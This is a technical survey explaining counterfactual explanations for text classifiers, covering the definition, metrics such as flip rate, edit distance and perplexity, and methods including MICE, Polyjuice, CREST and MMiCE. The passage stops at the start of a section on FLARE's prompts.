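# Counterfactual explanations for text classifiers: MICE, FLARE and the evidence on fidelity and text quality

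## What a counterfactual explanation is and how one is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, or a news story as sport or business. Most classifiers that researchers study are neural networks, whose decisions depend on so many numerical weights that nobody can find the reason for a decision by inspecting them.

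A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of an input, close to the original, to which the classifier gives a different label. For example, if a classifier labels "It is a bad movie" negative and "It is a great movie" positive, a reader can see that replacing "bad" with "great" changes the label, without examining the model's weights. According to Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, such comparisons can reveal bias against minorities, reliance on accidental correlations in the training data, and vulnerability to manipulation.

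Writing these edits by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. The two best-known are MICE, which trains a language model to fill in blanks, and FLARE, which prompts a large language model for the edit with plain-language instructions.

### Where the idea comes from

The term goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who wanted a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected by them. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Telling the applicant this can help them understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without describing the bank's software.

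They also gave a recipe for finding one. Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input moves:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes an output that differs from the target $y'$, and the second penalizes distance from the original input $x$. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ to give the first term more weight, and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

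The counterfactuals the search finds depend heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts law students' grades from an earlier grade average, an entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or negative. They had to force the variable to 0 or 1 to get meaningful answers. They concluded that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original input.

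Text makes this much harder, because there is no point halfway between "bad" and "great", and most strings of words are not sentences. Earlier work by Martens and Provost avoided the problem by only deleting words, for instance from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling it "adult". This keeps the search simple, but it cannot produce explanations that involve adding a word.

The idea also comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys that research and concludes that people explain an event by answering a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody has stated Q. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to point out that the animal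 has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all explanation works like this, because they hold that some questions have no foil, but the format fits a classifier with a fixed list of labels well.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) applies this point to text classification, arguing that a prediction is easier to understand as a preference for one class over another, and that choosing the other class is not trivial. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) illustrates how much this choice matters with a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is the drawer. The words "not in use" explain why the answer is not the bed, and deleting "not" would make the bed correct. The word "clean"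 explains why the answer is not the laundry hamper. Even for the same question and answer, the relevant part of the text depends on the foil, which is the alternative being compared with the answer.

### The definition for text

Write $x$ for the input, $f$ for the classifier, $y=f(x)$ for the label it gives, and $y'\neq y$ for the target label, the one that the edit is meant to produce. A counterfactual is then the closest text that gets the target label:

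$$x'=\arg\min_{c}\ d(x,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)=y'$$

*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. A looser version requires only that $f(x')\neq f(x)$. The two versions are equivalent when there are two labels, but not when there are three or more.

No method in use solves this problem. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 230-word review offers almost seven million ways to replace one word and more than twenty trillion ways to replace two. Practical methods search a small part of that space and return a text that is close and gets the new label, but a closer one may exist.

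The definition also doesn't require the edited text to be grammatical. Ross and colleagues add a requirement that edits be fluent, and readability is only one of their reasons. Garbled text may change the label because it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and such a change wouldn't show how the classifier treats normal writing.

### Adversarial examples, highlights and human edits

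An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though its true label stays the same. For instance, swapping a few words for synonyms can make a classifier label a review negative when any reader would still call it positive. The mathematics is nearly the same as for a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest label-changing alteration of an image as a counterfactual by another name. The aims differ, because an attacker needs the classifier to be wrong after the edit, whereas the edit in a counterfactual explanation may also correct a wrong answer.

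Researchers have not settled whether a counterfactual should change the true label as well as the classifier's output. In their survey, Wang and colleagues hold that it ideally changes both the human judgement and the classifier's. Ross and colleagues require only that the classifier's output change, which is the better rule for explanation. In one of their examples, a warm review of a wartime film ends in "7/10". MICE changed the rating to "4/10" and left the praise in place, and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. A human reader would presumably still consider the review favourable, so the edit falls short of the survey's ideal. But a developer would want to see it, because it suggests that the classifier was relying on the rating.

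A highlight marks the words in the input that contributed most to the label. Several techniques compute highlights, for example from gradients, which measure how strongly the classifier's output responds to a slight change in each word's numerical representation. A highlight has no foil. A reader who sees "7/10" marked in yellow knows that the rating mattered but cannot tell whether 6/10 would have been low enough to change the label. A highlight also cannot include a word that is not in the text.

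Human edits that change a text's true label are easy to confuse with counterfactual explanations. To make better training and test data, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label would apply, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The workers swapped adjectives, hinted at sarcasm, and changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". They did not consult a classifier, so their edits record what people think makes a review positive.

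When an edit changes a text's true label, a classifier may not predict the new label. Kaushik and colleagues trained a neural network on ordinary reviews, and it correctly labelled 79.3% of ordinary test reviews but only 55.7% of those rewritten to change their true label.

### The usual test sets and the two kinds of editor

Most experiments use the same two collections of text, in part because Kaushik's workers had already produced human edits for both. One is IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The reviews in Ross's experiments average about 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that length, a review can be changed in many places, and one strong phrase often has to outweigh several others.

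SNLI consists of pairs of short sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, each pair labeled by how the two relate. If the premise is that students are inside a lecture hall, the hypothesis "Students are indoors" follows from it, so the label is entailment. The hypothesis "Students are on the soccer field" conflicts with it, so the label is contradiction. If the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, the label is neutral. An editor may change the premise, the hypothesis or both. It has little text to work with and must get the logical relation right, whereas editing a film review mostly requires a change of tone.

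One kind of program writes the edits by masked infilling. It blanks out some words and a language model fills the gaps, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Given "There is a ___ moment" and a negative target, a suitable model might supply "terrible" or "dismal". Without further training, the model fills the gap with whatever fits the context, so developers usually train it with the wanted label placed in front of the text until it learns to fill the blanks to suit the label.

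The other kind uses an instruction-following language model, like those behind chat assistants. Such a model is first trained to continue text, then tuned with human feedback to carry out requests. The user describes the edit, perhaps with an example or two, and the model writes the whole new text. This works without further training and without anyone having to choose which parts of the text to blank out. But only the instruction keeps the model from rewriting more than it should, and the model has no information about the classifier unless the prompt includes it.

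### Flip rate

The first thing to measure is whether the edits work. For $N$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and their edited versions, the flip rate is the share to which the classifier gives a new label:

$$\text{FR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x'_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues use this formula. Ross and colleagues count an edit only if it reaches the target label, which replaces the condition by $f(x'_i)=y'_i$. The choice makes no difference on IMDB, but it can on SNLI. If the aim was to change entailment to contradiction and the classifier's new label is neutral, the edit counts as a success for Nguyen and colleagues but not for Ross and colleagues. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses both criteria. It revises an edit until it reaches the target label, but reports a flip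 rate that counts any change of label.

The name also varies. Both *iFlip* and the 2024 survey call the quantity validity. The survey notes that the $f$ in the formula need not be the classifier under study. Some researchers have people judge whether the label changed, and others use a separate strong model or a vote among several models. Such a score measures whether the new label fits the edited text, not whether the classifier under study would assign it.

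### Edit distance

Minimality, or how little of the text has changed, usually comes out as a Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of $x$ and the first $j$ words of $x'$. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+\mathbb{1}[x_i\neq x'_j]\end{cases}$$

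The three lines correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The value for the two complete texts is the raw distance.

The significance of a raw edit count depends on the length of the text. Four changed words are hardly noticeable in a 230-word review but amount to a rewrite of an eight-word hypothesis. Ross and colleagues therefore divide by the number of words in the original, which gives about 0.02 for the review and 0.5 for the hypothesis. They describe this score as ranging from 0 to 1, though an edit that adds a lot of text to a short input can push it above 1. Nguyen and colleagues report the raw distance and count tokens instead of words, so figures from the two papers are not comparable without conversion.

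*iFlip* departs from edit distance altogether. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{e}(x)$, that is meant to capture its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{SS}(x,x')=\frac{\mathbf{e}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{e}(x')}{\|\mathbf{e}(x)\|\,\|\mathbf{e}(x')\|}$$

Higher scores are better for similarity, while lower scores are better for edit distance. A thorough paraphrase may keep the meaning and score well on similarity but poorly on edit distance, because it replaces almost every word of the original.

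### Perplexity and text quality

Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$,

$$\text{PP}(x')=\left(\frac{1}{q_1}\times\frac{1}{q_2}\times\dots\times\frac{1}{q_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $z_i$ after seeing the ones before it. If a three-token text gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower values suggest more natural text. The usual model for this job is GPT-2, a small and by now old one from OpenAI.

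Perplexity is computed without reference to the original, so an edit to a badly written review tends to score badly even if it made the text no worse. Ross and colleagues avoid this by using a ratio. They hide the words of a text one at a time, measure how badly a language model predicts each hidden word, and divide the average for the edited text by the average for the original. A ratio of 1.0 means the edited text is as natural as the original.

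For a fuller judgement, researchers ask people, or nowadays more often another language model. Nguyen and colleagues have GPT-3.5 mark each edited text from 1 to 5 for grammar, for fluency and for cohesiveness, and the score for a method is the plain average of the marks $s$:

$$\text{Q}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x'_i)$$

These marks and the flip rate can both mislead, but even perfectly accurate scores would have to be read together. A program that returned every review unchanged would have an edit distance of zero and keep the original's text quality, but it would never flip a label. Replacing every negative review with "A great film" would flip nearly all the labels in flawless English, but none of the original text would be preserved.

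### Fidelity and faithfulness

None of these scores shows whether an edit explains anything. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which means that the edit changes the classifier's prediction and is measured by the flip rate, from faithfulness, which means that the edit shows what the classifier really relies on. They warn that other writers sometimes use the two words as synonyms. Either word may therefore refer to a flip rate in a given paper, and readers can check the formula to find out.

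A toy classifier illustrates the difference. It adds up a score for each word and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero and "negative" otherwise. "Bad" scores −2, "great" scores +2, a rating of 3/10 scores −4, and a rating of 8/10 scores +4. Every other word scores 0. The input is "Bad film, 3/10".

| Text | Score | Label | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad film, 3/10 | −2 − 4 = −6 | negative | (original) |
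| Great film, 3/10 | +2 − 4 = −2 | negative | 1 of 3 |
| Bad film, 8/10 | −2 + 4 = +2 | positive | 1 of 3 |
| Great film, 8/10 | +2 + 4 = +6 | positive | 2 of 3 |

Changing only the rating flips the label, but changing only the adjective does not, so "Bad film, 8/10" is the counterfactual that fits the definition. "Great film, 8/10" also flips the label and would get the maximum fidelity score, but anyone who took it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the adjective had to change.

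The other scores don't guard against this. Edit distance favours "Bad film, 8/10", which changes one word fewer. Text quality probably favours "Great film, 8/10", because it reads like something a person would write, while the shorter edit reads like a mistake. "Great film, 8/10" is probably also what a person would write if asked to make the review positive.

A second classifier has the same scores for "bad" and "great" but ignores ratings. It gives the original −2 and "Great film, 8/10" +2, so the same edit flips this classifier too. The two classifiers use different evidence, but this edit does not distinguish them. The one-word edits do, because "Bad film, 8/10" flips only the first classifier and "Great film, 3/10" flips only the second. An editor that always rewrote everything a person would associate with a good review could reach a perfect flip rate on both without showing how either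 works.

One remedy would be a stricter definition of minimality, which Ross and colleagues describe, where an edit is minimal if no part of it would flip the label by itself. "Great film, 8/10" is not minimal in this sense, because the new rating alone flips the label. An edit that changes two words contains two smaller edits to check, but one that changes forty words in a film review contains about a trillion. Ross and colleagues say that they could not find edits that meet this definition because the search required too much computation.

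Even an edit that passes the test describes only some of the facts that a decision depends on, as Wachter and colleagues point out, and a feature that it leaves unchanged may still have mattered. "Bad film, 8/10" correctly shows what it took to flip the first classifier. But someone who saw only that edit could easily conclude that the classifier ignores adjectives, though in a review without a rating the adjective would decide the label.

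## MICE and other fine-tuned editors

MICE explains a classifier without changing it, using a second model called the editor, a language model that fills in blanks. It first trains the editor to fill blanks with words that suit a given label. Then it blanks out some of the words in the text to be explained, has the editor fill the blanks in many different ways, and runs the classifier on the results to find one that gets the target label.

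Ross and colleagues published MICE in August 2021 with models that are small by today's standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but most later fine-tuned editors still keep some of the method's steps and replace others.

### Training the editor

The editor is based on T5, a Google language model already trained to fill gaps in ordinary text. Ross and colleagues fine-tuned it on the texts used to train the classifier.

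For each text, MICE first works out which tokens matter most to the classifier. Inside the classifier, every token is a list of numbers, its embedding. Write $e_{ij}$ for the $j$-th number in the embedding of token $i$, and $s_y$ for the score that the classifier gives to label $y$ before it converts scores into probabilities. The importance of token $i$ is

$$a_i=\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial s_y}{\partial e_{ij}}\right|$$

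Each term is the size of a gradient. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the change, so a word that counts against the label can rank as high as one that counts for it.

MICE then masks the highest-ranking tokens. The share varies at random between 20% and 55%, and neighbouring masked tokens merge into a single blank. The label goes in front of the masked text, and the editor has to restore the missing words. If $\tilde{x}$ is the masked text and $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the missing tokens, training minimizes

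$$L_{\text{fill}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t},\tilde{x},y)$$

which is small when the editor gives a high probability to the words that were really there.

One of the IMDB reviews that Ross and colleagues print is a short, favourable notice of a mildly scary film. It comes from the test set, so the editor never trained on it, but a training example made from a similar review would look like this:

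> label: positive. input: … I especially liked the ___ choices with the parents …

The missing word is "non-cliche". From thousands of such examples, the editor learns that blanks in positive reviews tend to contain praise and blanks in negative reviews tend to contain complaints. The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't need pairs of opposite reviews for training, since nobody has written such pairs for most tasks.

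The label in front can be the true one or the one the classifier predicted. Using predicted labels suits a user who has no labelled data, and it led to slightly smaller edits on all three of the tasks that Ross and colleagues tried.

MICE requires access to the classifier's internals because it uses gradients, which cannot be obtained from the outputs alone. Ross and colleagues describe the method as "model-agnostic" but also state that the classifier must be differentiable from end to end. MICE therefore works with nearly any neural network whose weights the user has, but not with a set of hand-written rules or a commercial classifier that returns only a label over the internet.

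### Searching for the edit

To edit a review, MICE again ranks the review's tokens by gradient and masks the top ones, but now it puts the target label in front. For the favourable review of the scary film, the editor receives the label "negative" followed by the masked review, and it fills the gaps to fit that label.

MICE has to mask enough of the review that the remaining text doesn't outweigh what the editor writes, but masking too much makes the edit larger than necessary. It looks for the smallest share that works, using a four-level binary search between 0% and 55%. At each level, the editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways. If the classifier gives any of these versions the target label, the search tries a smaller share next. Otherwise, it tries a larger one.

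The review has about 90 words. Ross and colleagues print the finished edit without the steps that led to it, so the following run is invented. For simplicity, it counts words instead of tokens.

| Level | Share masked | Words masked | Does any of the 15 fillings flip the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 25 | yes, so try fewer |
| 2 | 13.8% | 12 | yes, so try fewer |
| 3 | 6.9% | 6 | no, so try more |
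| 4 | 10.3% | 9 | yes |

The 15 fillings differ because the editor draws each word at random from the most likely candidates. It uses at most the top 30, and among those only enough to make up 95% of the probability.

If none of the fillings flips the label, MICE keeps the three texts with the highest probability of the target label and starts a new round from each. This beam search, with a beam width of three, runs for at most three rounds. Ross and colleagues write that the search stops as soon as an edit succeeds, but also that they score the smallest edit when MICE finds several. All four levels of a round therefore presumably finish before the search stops.

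The real edit of this review changed eight or nine words. In the original, the film's suspense just crossed the line "from G to PG" (two American age ratings), which the edit changed to "from silly to uninteresting". The "non-cliche choices" became "cliched" ones. In a list of similar films, *Troll* became "Trusty", which is very unlikely to have affected the classifier. In the new text, the reviewer still "especially liked" the clichéd choices and ends by calling the film "a great choice".

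These oddities follow from how the search works. MICE replaces every masked span, so it also changes words that don't need to change for the label to flip. It ranks candidates only by the probability of the target label, not by coherence, so any fluency in the result comes from the editor's training.

The binary search can also miss small edits. If masking a given share of the text fails, the search moves on to larger shares, on the assumption that masking less would fail too. But it tests only 15 random fillings at each level, so the editor may not produce a small edit that would have worked.

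Heavy masking also tended to make T5's output break down after the 28th blank. T5 was originally trained with 15% of each text masked, but the search can mask up to 55%. Ross and colleagues reduced the number of blanks by merging those only a word or two apart. When the output still broke down, they kept the usable part, put the original words back in the remaining gaps, and had the editor continue from the three most promising versions.

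### What an edit costs

The number of candidates in a round is the number of texts in the beam, times the number of search levels, times the number of fillings per level. The first round starts from one text and later rounds from three:

$$1\times4\times15=60\qquad\qquad 3\times4\times15=180$$

A search that uses all three rounds therefore produces $60+180+180=420$ candidates. For each one, the editor generates a filling and the classifier labels the result. The gradients add little computation, because MICE computes them only once per round for each text in the beam.

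Ross and colleagues report that MICE takes an average of about 15 seconds per IMDB review, so 5,000 reviews take about 21 hours. They tested on 5,000 of the 25,000 available reviews, citing the computational demands, which they call the method's main shortcoming.

A more precise binary search would add relatively little computation. Four levels divide the range from 0% to 55% into steps of about 3.4 percentage points, or eight tokens in an average review. A fifth level would halve the step and add 15 candidates for each text in the beam. It would take far more computation to check which of the changed words are necessary, as the stricter definition of minimality requires.

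### Results on three tasks

Ross and colleagues tested MICE on IMDB and two harder tasks, Newsgroups and RACE. In Newsgroups, the classifier sorts messages from online discussion groups into six broad topics. RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. In one RACE passage, a letter-writer promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the classifier answers that Ann will come by train. MICE replaced the mention of the station with "your home on foot", and the classifier's answer changed to "on foot".

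The classifiers were built on RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, and had test accuracies of 95.9%, 85.3% and 84%. The target was always the label that the classifier ranked second most likely, presumably the easiest to reach. The table gives results for the version trained on labels predicted by the classifier.

| Test set | Texts | Flip rate | Edit distance per original word | Fluency ratio |
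|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 7,307 | 0.992 | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE | 4,934 | 0.915 | 0.331 | 0.981 |

MICE flipped the classifier's prediction for every film review, but changed 17.3% of the words on average. The averages for Newsgroups and RACE were 26.1% and 33.1%. In a review of 230 words, 17.3% is about 40 words, more than a reader can easily take in as the reason for a decision. The percentage varied widely between reviews, though. With an editor trained on true labels, 902 of the 5,000 IMDB edits changed at most 5% of the words.

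The fluency ratios are all close to 1, so by this measure the edited texts were about as natural as the originals. But Ross and colleagues scored fluency with T5, the same model they had built the editor from, so the scores may be too favorable.

### Why the search secures the flip and training shrinks the edit

To find out what each part of the method contributes, Ross and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the IMDB results:

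| Version of MICE | Flip rate | Edit distance per original word |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.000 | 0.173 |
| Random masks in training | 1.000 | 0.257 |
| Label given in training but not in the search | 0.999 | 0.327 |
| No further training of T5 | 0.995 | 0.360 |
| Label given in the search but not in training | 0.997 | 0.362 |
| No labels at either stage | 0.994 | 0.369 |

The flip rate hardly changes, but the edits more than double in size. Even T5 without fine-tuning flipped the classifier's prediction for 99.5% of the film reviews.

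A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each candidate has a probability $q$ of flipping the label, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $K$ candidates succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

If each candidate independently had a one in twenty chance of flipping the classifier's prediction, the 60 candidates of the first round would include a success 95% of the time. With a one in a hundred chance, a full search of 420 candidates would still succeed more than 98% of the time. Real candidates are not independent, since they share masks and starting texts, but a poor editor can still reach a nearly perfect flip rate because MICE tries so many edits and checks each with the classifier.

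Ross and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the editor more likely to succeed when few words are masked, so the binary search can settle on a smaller share. The ablations support this explanation. An editor fine-tuned on film reviews without labels needed edits about as large as T5 did without fine-tuning (0.362 and 0.360), so familiarity with film reviews did not help by itself. Fine-tuning with labels led to smaller edits, especially when the classifier's gradients were used to choose which words to mask.

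On tasks harder than film reviews, the search cannot fully make up for a less well-trained editor. When Ross and colleagues trained the RACE editor with random masks, the flip rate fell from 91.5% to 79.9%. On Newsgroups, T5 without fine-tuning reached a flip rate of 94.1% but changed 41.8% of the words.

### Comparison with human edits

Ross and colleagues also compared MICE's edits with human edits. They used IMDB reviews that Gardner and colleagues had rewritten by hand to change the true label, and kept the 76 for which the rewrite also changed their classifier's prediction. MICE changed the prediction for all 76 as well.

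The human edits were smaller, with an average distance of 0.149 per word against 0.179 for MICE. Ross and colleagues consider the two comparable. But both averages cover the same reviews, and every human edit in the set flipped the classifier, so MICE missed a smaller successful edit for at least some of the reviews. The people who made the human edits were not trying to flip this classifier.

On average, MICE also changed only 29.8% of the original words that people had changed. Ross and colleagues point out that the two sets of edits need not match, since their purposes differ, and suggest that one text may have several informative edits. This suggestion is plausible and fits Wachter and colleagues' warning that a single edit shows only some of the facts behind a decision. Ross and colleagues also tried MICE as a debugging tool, including on a classifier with a planted flaw.

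### Polyjuice: an editor trained without the classifier

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) edits text without using the classifier. Its editor is GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of similar sentences, and it needs neither gradients nor a target label. The user chooses the kind of change with one of eight control codes, such as negation, insertion or deletion. In "A dog is embraced by the woman", the code for changing a quantity turned "A dog" into "Three dogs", and the code for swapping a single word turned "embraced" into "attacked". The user can also mark where the change should go, or leave both choices to the model.

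Wu and colleagues took training pairs from six existing collections, some written by people for earlier counterfactual research, and added pairs of similar sentences that they found in other datasets. They made 657,144 training examples from 186,451 pairs, with blanks that covered anything from only the changed words to the entire sentence. A filter discards a generated sentence if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original.

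Since Polyjuice has no target label, many of its edits leave the label unchanged. Wu and colleagues had crowd workers label the outputs, and 40% to 63% of the outputs, depending on the task, kept the original sentence's label. Wu and colleagues regard such edits as useful too. In their example, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" positive, and it gives the same label when "kids" becomes "no one" or "great" becomes "scary". Those edits expose a mistake by the classifier, but they are not counterfactual explanations because the prediction doesn't change, and MICE would discard them in its search for edits that change it.

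To explain a particular classifier with Polyjuice, the user has to run the classifier on Polyjuice's outputs and select from them. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) says this filtering turns the outputs into explanations, but questions how well they reflect the classifier when it takes no part in writing them. MICE also filters its candidates by the classifier's output. Unlike Polyjuice, it uses gradients to choose where to edit, and it edits its best failed candidates again in another round.

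### TIGTEC: other ways to rank words

*TIGTEC* (2023) objects to Polyjuice on more practical grounds, because Polyjuice needs example counterfactuals to train on and many classification tasks have none. Like MICE, TIGTEC (Token Importance Guided Text Counterfactuals) searches for an edit by starting from the words that matter most to the classifier, but its method for ranking those words can be replaced.

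There are two common ways to measure a word's importance. One uses gradients or other internal quantities. The other changes the input and measures the effect on the output, for example by deleting "great" and recording how far the probability of "positive" falls. A method that can use the second kind can explain a classifier whose weights are secret, but the second kind takes more computation. Deleting each token of a 230-token review in turn takes 230 runs of the classifier, while a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

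### AutoCAD: a stronger push towards the label

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) combines gradients and T5 as MICE does, but uses the edits as extra training data. The aim is to stop classifiers from relying on accidental patterns, for example by treating any negation as a sign of contradiction. The edits therefore have to change the true label, but they don't have to be as small as possible.

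AutoCAD therefore drops the search and masks a fixed share of the words, chosen by gradient. After the editor fills the gaps, AutoCAD runs the classifier on the result and discards the text if it doesn't get the intended label. For example, it turned the entailment pair "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" and "The men riding together" into a contradiction by changing the second sentence to "The men riding horses".

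Without hundreds of candidates to choose from, the editor has to follow the label more reliably. Wen and colleagues were concerned that an editor trained only to restore missing words would take its cues from the surrounding text and ignore the label in front. They added a second term to the training objective, which penalizes the editor for giving the original words a high probability when the label is wrong:

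$$L=L_{\text{fill}}-\alpha\sum_{\hat{y}\neq y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big(1-p(w_t\mid w_{<t},\tilde{x},\hat{y})\big)$$

Suppose the masked word in a positive review is "great". If the editor still gives "great" a probability of 0.9 when the label is "negative", the penalty is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1. The weight $\alpha$ was 1 for sentence pairs and 0.3 for sentiment. The choice of masked words matters because words like "the" fit any label. Wen and colleagues found that penalizing words outside the important spans made the editor worse.

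The same objective could probably help an editor meant for explanation, but AutoCAD as a whole is poorly suited to that purpose. When it discards a generated text, the input is left without an explanation. Wen and colleagues also start only from texts that the classifier labels correctly, because they assume the gradients are then more likely to identify the right words. This excludes misclassified texts, which are often the ones a developer most wants explained.

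### CREST: learned masks instead of a search

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, replaced the gradients as well as the search. Alexis Ross, the first author of the MICE paper, is also the second author of this one. CREST gets its masks from a rationalizer, a classifier in two parts that train together. The first part selects some of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. If $m_i$ is 1 for a selected token and 0 for the rest, and the text has $n$ tokens, the selection has to satisfy

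$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i\le\lceil Bn\rceil$$

where $B$ is a budget that the developer sets. With a budget of 30%, the first part may select up to 69 tokens of a 230-token review. Since the second part has nothing else to go on, training favours selections that carry the label. CREST masks the selected words, puts the opposite label in front, and has a T5 editor fill the gaps, as in MICE.

This takes a single pass, whereas MICE may need hundreds of candidates. But the size of the mask no longer depends on the text, so a review whose label would flip with one changed word gets as large a mask as any other. The masks also show which words the rationalizer uses, and these may be the wrong words for explaining a different classifier that is already in service.

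Treviso and colleagues argue that searching for the smallest edit does harm. They tested this by running MICE on IMDB reviews with its binary search and with fixed masks, then using a separate RoBERTa classifier to judge whether each edited review had the target label. With the search, 72.1% of the edits passed, at an edit distance of 0.20, compared with 83.2% at a distance of 0.65 when half of the tokens were masked.

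To make the comparison even, Treviso and colleagues gave MICE a different classifier and switched off its check for a successful flip, so these figures are not MICE's flip rates. But they show that an edit just large enough to flip one classifier often fails to flip another. This is a drawback when producing training data, because the new label has to be right. It matters less for an explanation, which only has to flip the classifier being explained.

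When Treviso and colleagues discarded the edits that CREST's own classifier rejected in the same experiments, the share of IMDB edits that passed the outside judge rose from 75.8% to 86.4% with a 30% budget. On SNLI, it rose from 75.5% to 96.4%. As with AutoCAD, this filtering leaves some inputs with no edit.

CREST's selection step is also differentiable, unlike MICE's ranking and cut-off. Treviso and colleagues use this to train a new rationalizer that selects matching words in a text and its counterfactual.

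### MMiCE: other languages and several labels at once

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) notes that researchers had tested MICE, CREST and similar methods only on English datasets. *Macro* (2026) responds by applying preference optimization to counterfactual explanations in several languages. Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. In a master's thesis at a Chilean university, *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, Benoit Cea (2026) instead adapted MICE itself and named the result MMiCE.

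Much of the work was repairing existing software. Benoit Cea rewrote the original code, which depended on a library that its developers had since abandoned, and corrected faulty settings in mT5, the multilingual version of T5, for the markers that stand for blanks. He also used the smallest versions of T5 and mT5 and trained only a small set of added weights, so laboratories with little computing power can use the method. The search keeps MICE's beam width of three, its four levels and its 15 fillings.

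He tested MMiCE on IMDB, on about 4,500 Chilean tweets labelled for hate speech, and on 42,000 Spanish radiology reports. He had to change the method for the reports because one report can have several labels, such as nodules, a cyst and an area of condensation in the lung, which leaves no single alternative label to aim for. MMiCE picks the finding to which the classifier assigns the highest probability and tries to edit the report so that the classifier predicts that the finding is absent.

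For this task, Benoit Cea also dropped the absolute value when ranking words, to distinguish words that raise the probability of a finding from words that lower it, and then reversed the order. This raised the flip rate from 85.6% to 99.7% with one combination of settings. The change was smaller with the other five, and with one of those the flip rate fell slightly. It is unclear why the reversal helps, because the thesis contains contradictory accounts of what it does. In the method chapter, he writes that words in favour of the finding are masked last, but in the discussion of the results he attributes the improvement to masking exactly those words.

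The thesis also claims that MMiCE makes smaller edits than MICE on IMDB, with a score of 0.133 or 0.146 against 0.173. But the numbers don't support the claim, because Ross and colleagues counted words while Benoit Cea counted characters, and their studies explained different classifiers. The claimed speed-up is doubtful too. MMiCE took about 44 seconds per review, and the original code took 1,254 seconds when Benoit Cea reran it. That is more than 80 times the 15 seconds that Ross and colleagues reported, which suggests a problem with the rerun or a large difference in hardware.

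His main hypothesis was that the search would produce better text if it chose among successful edits using a measure suited to the domain. He tried MAUVE, which compares the statistical make-up of two collections of texts, instead of edit distance. On the tweets, MAUVE gave the lowest perplexity with a Spanish label in front of the text and the highest with an English one. On the radiology reports, it had the worst average of the three measures he tried.

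Whatever the measure, the edits read less naturally than the originals. Average perplexity rose from 256 to between 311 and 338 on IMDB, and roughly doubled on the radiology reports, from 166 to between 310 and 364. Small differences between settings probably mean little, because the averages are unstable. One IMDB configuration averaged 319 on 1,000 reviews but 71 on an earlier sample of 100.

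## FLARE and other prompting methods

FLARE prompts a large language model three times in sequence and uses the third response as the counterfactual, with no trained editor or search. It needs only a label from the classifier, so unlike MICE, it works without access to the classifier's weights.

*Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, by Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, presented FLARE in September 2023. The January 2024 revision has different experiments and does not use the name FLARE, though later papers still do.

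### The three prompts

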